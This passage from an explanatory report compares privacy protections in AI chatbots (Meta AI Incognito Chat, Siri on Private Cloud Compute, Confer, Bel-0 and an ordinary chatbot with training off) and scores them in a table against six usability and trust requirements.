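Turning the protection on for everyone mattered too, judging by Instagram, which Meta also owns. Meta had offered optional end-to-end encryption for Instagram's direct messages since 2021. It withdrew the option on 8 May 2026, saying very few people had used it, according to *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*. Some outsiders suspected the real reason was pressure from police and child-safety groups. Both could be true, and an option few people use is easier to withdraw under pressure.

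The last two rows of the table are still open problems. In the 1999 study, eight participants obtained their colleagues' keys, but only three wondered whether to trust the keys. WhatsApp's servers supply the keys, so whoever controls them could supply a false one. Meta now has a public log of keys that automates part of the check, but probably few users have ever compared codes. Backups are the bigger gap in practice, since police can ask a cloud company for an ordinary backup and read the messages in it.

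People also remain confused about what the encryption covers. In April 2025 WhatsApp launched Advanced Chat Privacy, the setting that keeps a chat out of AI features. A viral post then falsely claimed that Meta's AI could access people's private conversations unless they turned the setting on. EFF's *What WhatsApp’s “Advanced Chat Privacy” Really Does* (2025) traces the confusion to the several ways people can call up Meta AI, including from inside a group chat. The setting is also weaker than it looks, because anyone in a chat can normally switch it off, though EFF notes that a group's administrator can prevent this.

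A viral post doesn't show how many people believed it. Those who did were still protected, because WhatsApp encrypts people's messages whether or not they understand encryption. But a private AI mode that people have to choose won't protect the woman with the lump if she is in the wrong mode.

### Incognito Chat from the user's side

To start an Incognito Chat, she opens her one-to-one conversation with Meta AI in WhatsApp and taps a new icon (Quartz, 2026). She then types as usual, without needing a key, a new app or another account. Meta has therefore copied most of what worked in 2016.

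Meta AI's Incognito mode is not the default. The ordinary chat, which Meta can read, is one tap away, so Fox News advises people to read the "How it works" screen and look for the Incognito label before asking anything sensitive. The name may also mislead people. In a web browser, an incognito window hides pages from the browser's own history but not from the websites. Meta can't read chats in its Incognito mode, and someone who learns this from WhatsApp might expect the same of another chatbot's temporary mode, where the company still receives readable text.

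She gives up continuity. Closing the app or locking the phone ends the session and removes its context, according to TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026). Many phones lock automatically after about a minute, so if she puts hers down to answer the door, she may come back to an empty screen and have to explain about her sister again. The chatbot won't remember the lump next week, and she can't send it a photo of the clinic's letter because the mode handles only text.

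Losing the chat protects her from people at home. The women in the menstrual health study who shared a phone with their mother or sister would have had little to hide, because the chat is gone by the time anyone else picks up the phone. She can still undo this protection by taking a screenshot, which may end up in a shared photo album. If she reports a bad answer to Meta, she also sends the company that exchange in readable form.

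Will Cathcart, who runs WhatsApp, described the system as "running a giant phone for AI and we don't have the passcode", in an interview reproduced in *WhatsApp Adds Meta AI Chats That Are Built to Be Fully Private*. The metaphor fits the software, but the hardware sits in Meta's own building, and recent attacks on such hardware show that someone with physical access may be able to bypass its protections.

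Outsiders' ability to check the system has lagged behind its design. In May the security firm Secorizon examined 40 sections of the public log that Cloudflare keeps and found that 30 had never moved past their starting state and nobody had set up the other ten. TechRepublic notes that this doesn't show Meta could read anything. *Meta AI’s Incognito Chat*, an essay that strongly supports the product, criticizes Meta for only partly delivering the access it promised to researchers.

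Meta doesn't appear to have published any usage figures for Incognito Chat, and in mid-August its launch page still described the mode as rolling out. Usage matters because people have to choose the mode, as they did with Instagram's encryption.

### Confer and passkeys

Confer, Moxie Marlinspike's chatbot, requires a little more setup. The user registers and creates a passkey, which she unlocks with her face, a fingerprint or the device's PIN, according to heise online's *Confer*.

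A passkey is a secret that her device creates for one website. The device can prove that it holds the secret without sending it, so she has no password to forget or to type into a fake site. Confer also derives its encryption keys from the passkey, and those keys stay on her device.

So she doesn't have to do the tasks that Whitten and Tygar's participants failed at. She never sees a key, chooses a pass phrase or publishes anything. She also doesn't have to find a colleague's key, because she is communicating with a TEE, which identifies itself to her device through attestation.

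This convenience may reduce her privacy at home, because if the phone's PIN unlocks the passkey, a partner who knows the PIN can probably open her chats. Losing the phone may be less harmful than losing a PGP key, since Apple and Google usually copy passkeys to a person's other devices. But the copies help only if Confer can then restore the chat history, and neither heise online nor Gizmodo covers recovery.

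They also leave out the price and which devices can't use the service. heise online could not establish which model answers the questions and assumed it was an open one, such as Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Not naming the model is a serious omission for anyone with a medical question, because open models range from ones that fit on a phone to ones that need a rack of servers.

According to Constantin, Marlinspike told the economist Tyler Cowen that only users can read their Confer chats. Confer's design supports this claim for software attacks, but Marlinspike, like Meta, relies on the hardware to protect against other attacks.

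### Siri, Bel-0 and the training switch

Siri requires the least effort from its users, who only have to speak. In June 2026, Apple rebuilt Siri on a version of Google's Gemini with 1.2 trillion parameters (Stan, 2026, *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC*). At 4 bits each, those parameters would take up 600 GB, 75 times the memory of an 8 GB phone, so many of a user's questions have to be processed off the phone.

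The same convenience creates a new privacy risk, because Siri can now look at what is on the screen and act on it, including messages from friends who never agreed to this. In *Signal blocks AI assistants from snooping on your encrypted messages*, Cluley accepts that some people will like this for adding events to a calendar, but not when the screen shows a confidential conversation.

Coverage of Bel-0's launch promised more privacy than the public demo provided. 4Nieuws' *Belfort AI* (2026) reports that on 30 November the Belgian newspaper De Tijd wrote that users could be certain nobody could read their data. That was untrue of the demo because of the shared key, and a reader who trusted the article would have had good reason to type something private into the demo.

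WIRED's reporter also got answers that were partly or entirely wrong, according to Le Fil IA's *Belfort Labs dévoile Bel-0, un prototype de chatbot chiffré* (2026), a summary that software wrote and nobody checked before publication. According to the same summary, Bel-0 is about 70 times slower than a conventional chatbot and costs more than 600 times as much to run. Those ratios suit a research demo, which is how Belfort presents Bel-0. Belfort states that the question and answer together can't exceed 513 tokens, or about 385 words.

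The fifth product is one most people already have, an ordinary chatbot such as ChatGPT with training switched off. Switching off training changes nothing else, so software still scans messages and staff may still read some.

### The five products scored

"Yes" means that the product meets the requirement for most people likely to use it, apart from small exceptions. "Not known" means that no published evidence settles it. To get a "yes" on the first requirement, a product has to protect users from both the company and someone at home, since lay users fear both. The marks for the fourth requirement, which compares what the user sees with what happens, are the least certain because nobody has tested what users of the four private products believe about those products.

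| Requirement | Incognito Chat | Siri on Private Cloud Compute | Confer | Bel-0 preview | Ordinary chatbot, training off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stops the party the user fears | Yes: Meta's staff can't read the chat through software, and it doesn't stay on the phone | Partly: it keeps out Apple's and Google's staff, but not someone who can unlock the phone | Partly: it keeps out Confer's staff, but the phone's PIN may open it | No: testers share a key, so Belfort could read questions | No: staff, courts and relatives can still get at chats |
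| 2. Works without setup | Partly: nothing to set up, but she has to choose it each time | Yes: it protects every request that goes to these servers | Partly: she has to find it, register and create a passkey | Yes: the web page sets up the encryption | No: she has to find the switch |
| 3. Costs little | Partly: free, but text only, without history or memory | Partly: no extra charge, but it needs a recent phone | Not known: no evidence on price or quality | No: slow, with a weak model | Yes: the same answers at the same price |
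| 4. Matches what the screen implies | Partly: Meta says nobody can read chats, but someone who tampered with a server might | Not known: no evidence that people can tell when a question leaves the phone | Partly: a similar claim with the same weakness | No: it invites secrets that it can't protect | Partly: it stops most training, but many people expect it to do more |
| 5. Someone independent can check it | Partly: two audits and a public log, but the audits came before this mode and the log had gaps | Yes: a public log that Apple can't secretly edit, and hardware from more than one company | Partly: the code is public, but the model is unnamed | Partly: Belfort publishes its method, but can't prove which program the server ran | No: outsiders can't see how the company handles chats |
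| 6. Survives a lost phone or password | No: locking the phone is enough to lose the chat | Not known: no evidence on what happens to the history | Not known: passkeys can move to a new phone, but chats may not | No: the history stays on one device | Yes: it comes back when she logs in again |

Some marks are debatable. Siri's "yes" on the fifth requirement assumes that Apple has finished phasing in the protections it planned for Google's data centres last summer. Someone worried that a state might tamper with a server would give Incognito Chat a lower mark on the first requirement. Bel-0's "yes" on setup depends on the shared key. With individual keys, its mark on the first requirement would rise to "partly", but the long upload would change its mark on setup to "no".

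### Where the marks cluster

Only six of the 30 cells are "yes", and no product has more than two of them. Twelve are "partly", eight are "no" and four are unknown.

The products do best on setup and independent checking, with four of the five meeting each requirement at least partly. Neither result is surprising, because the companies have mostly learned from messaging that setup needs to be easy, and attestation and public logs were built to allow checking. There is much less evidence, though, that outsiders actually use these tools.

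The products do badly on two requirements. No product fully matches what its screen implies, though the reasons differ. Bel-0's page prompts users for secrets, Meta and Marlinspike state a strong guarantee without its exceptions, and people overestimate what the training switch does. Better wording could easily fix much of this.

Recovery after losing a phone is harder, and only the ordinary chatbot clearly allows it, because the company keeps a copy of the history that it can read. Incognito Chat is the only product that gets a "yes" on the first requirement, and it does so by keeping no history, so none of the five products meets both requirements.

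This also explains why an ordinary chatbot is so hard to give up. Its two good marks are for cost and recovery, which people notice every day, while Siri's two are for setup and checking, which hardly anyone notices. Someone who tried the products for a week would probably pick the ordinary chatbot, even if she cared about privacy.

An AI company can copy WhatsApp only up to a point. WhatsApp's switch to end-to-end encryption in 2016 took away nothing that users valued, so the company could make it for everyone. If Meta made Incognito Chat the default, people would lose their old conversations, the chatbot's memory and the ability to send it pictures, and many would be annoyed. Instagram's experience suggests that few people will use the private mode if it stays optional. To avoid both problems, a provider would have to offer a private mode that remembers past conversations.

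The technology for a saved chat history that the company can't read already exists. Passkeys can carry a key from an old phone to a new one, WhatsApp offers encrypted backups, and Proton stores Lumo's chats in a form that it can't open. Cathcart says that WhatsApp may develop a way to keep some Incognito conversations. A partner who knows the user's PIN could again read saved chats, so the history would need a separate lock and a way to leave a chat out. But a company could turn it on for everyone and so protect all users' chats from its own staff, which a separate private mode can't do.

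People need different requirements met, so the marks shouldn't be added up to find a winner. Someone who shares a phone should give most weight to the first requirement and use Incognito Chat. Someone who has confided in a chatbot for months, like the man who built a companion in ChatGPT, needs the sixth, but the evidence doesn't yet show that any of the four private products would keep that history safe. If the woman with the lump has Incognito Chat on her phone, it is the best of the five for this one question. She should turn off web search first and copy down the answer before the screen locks.
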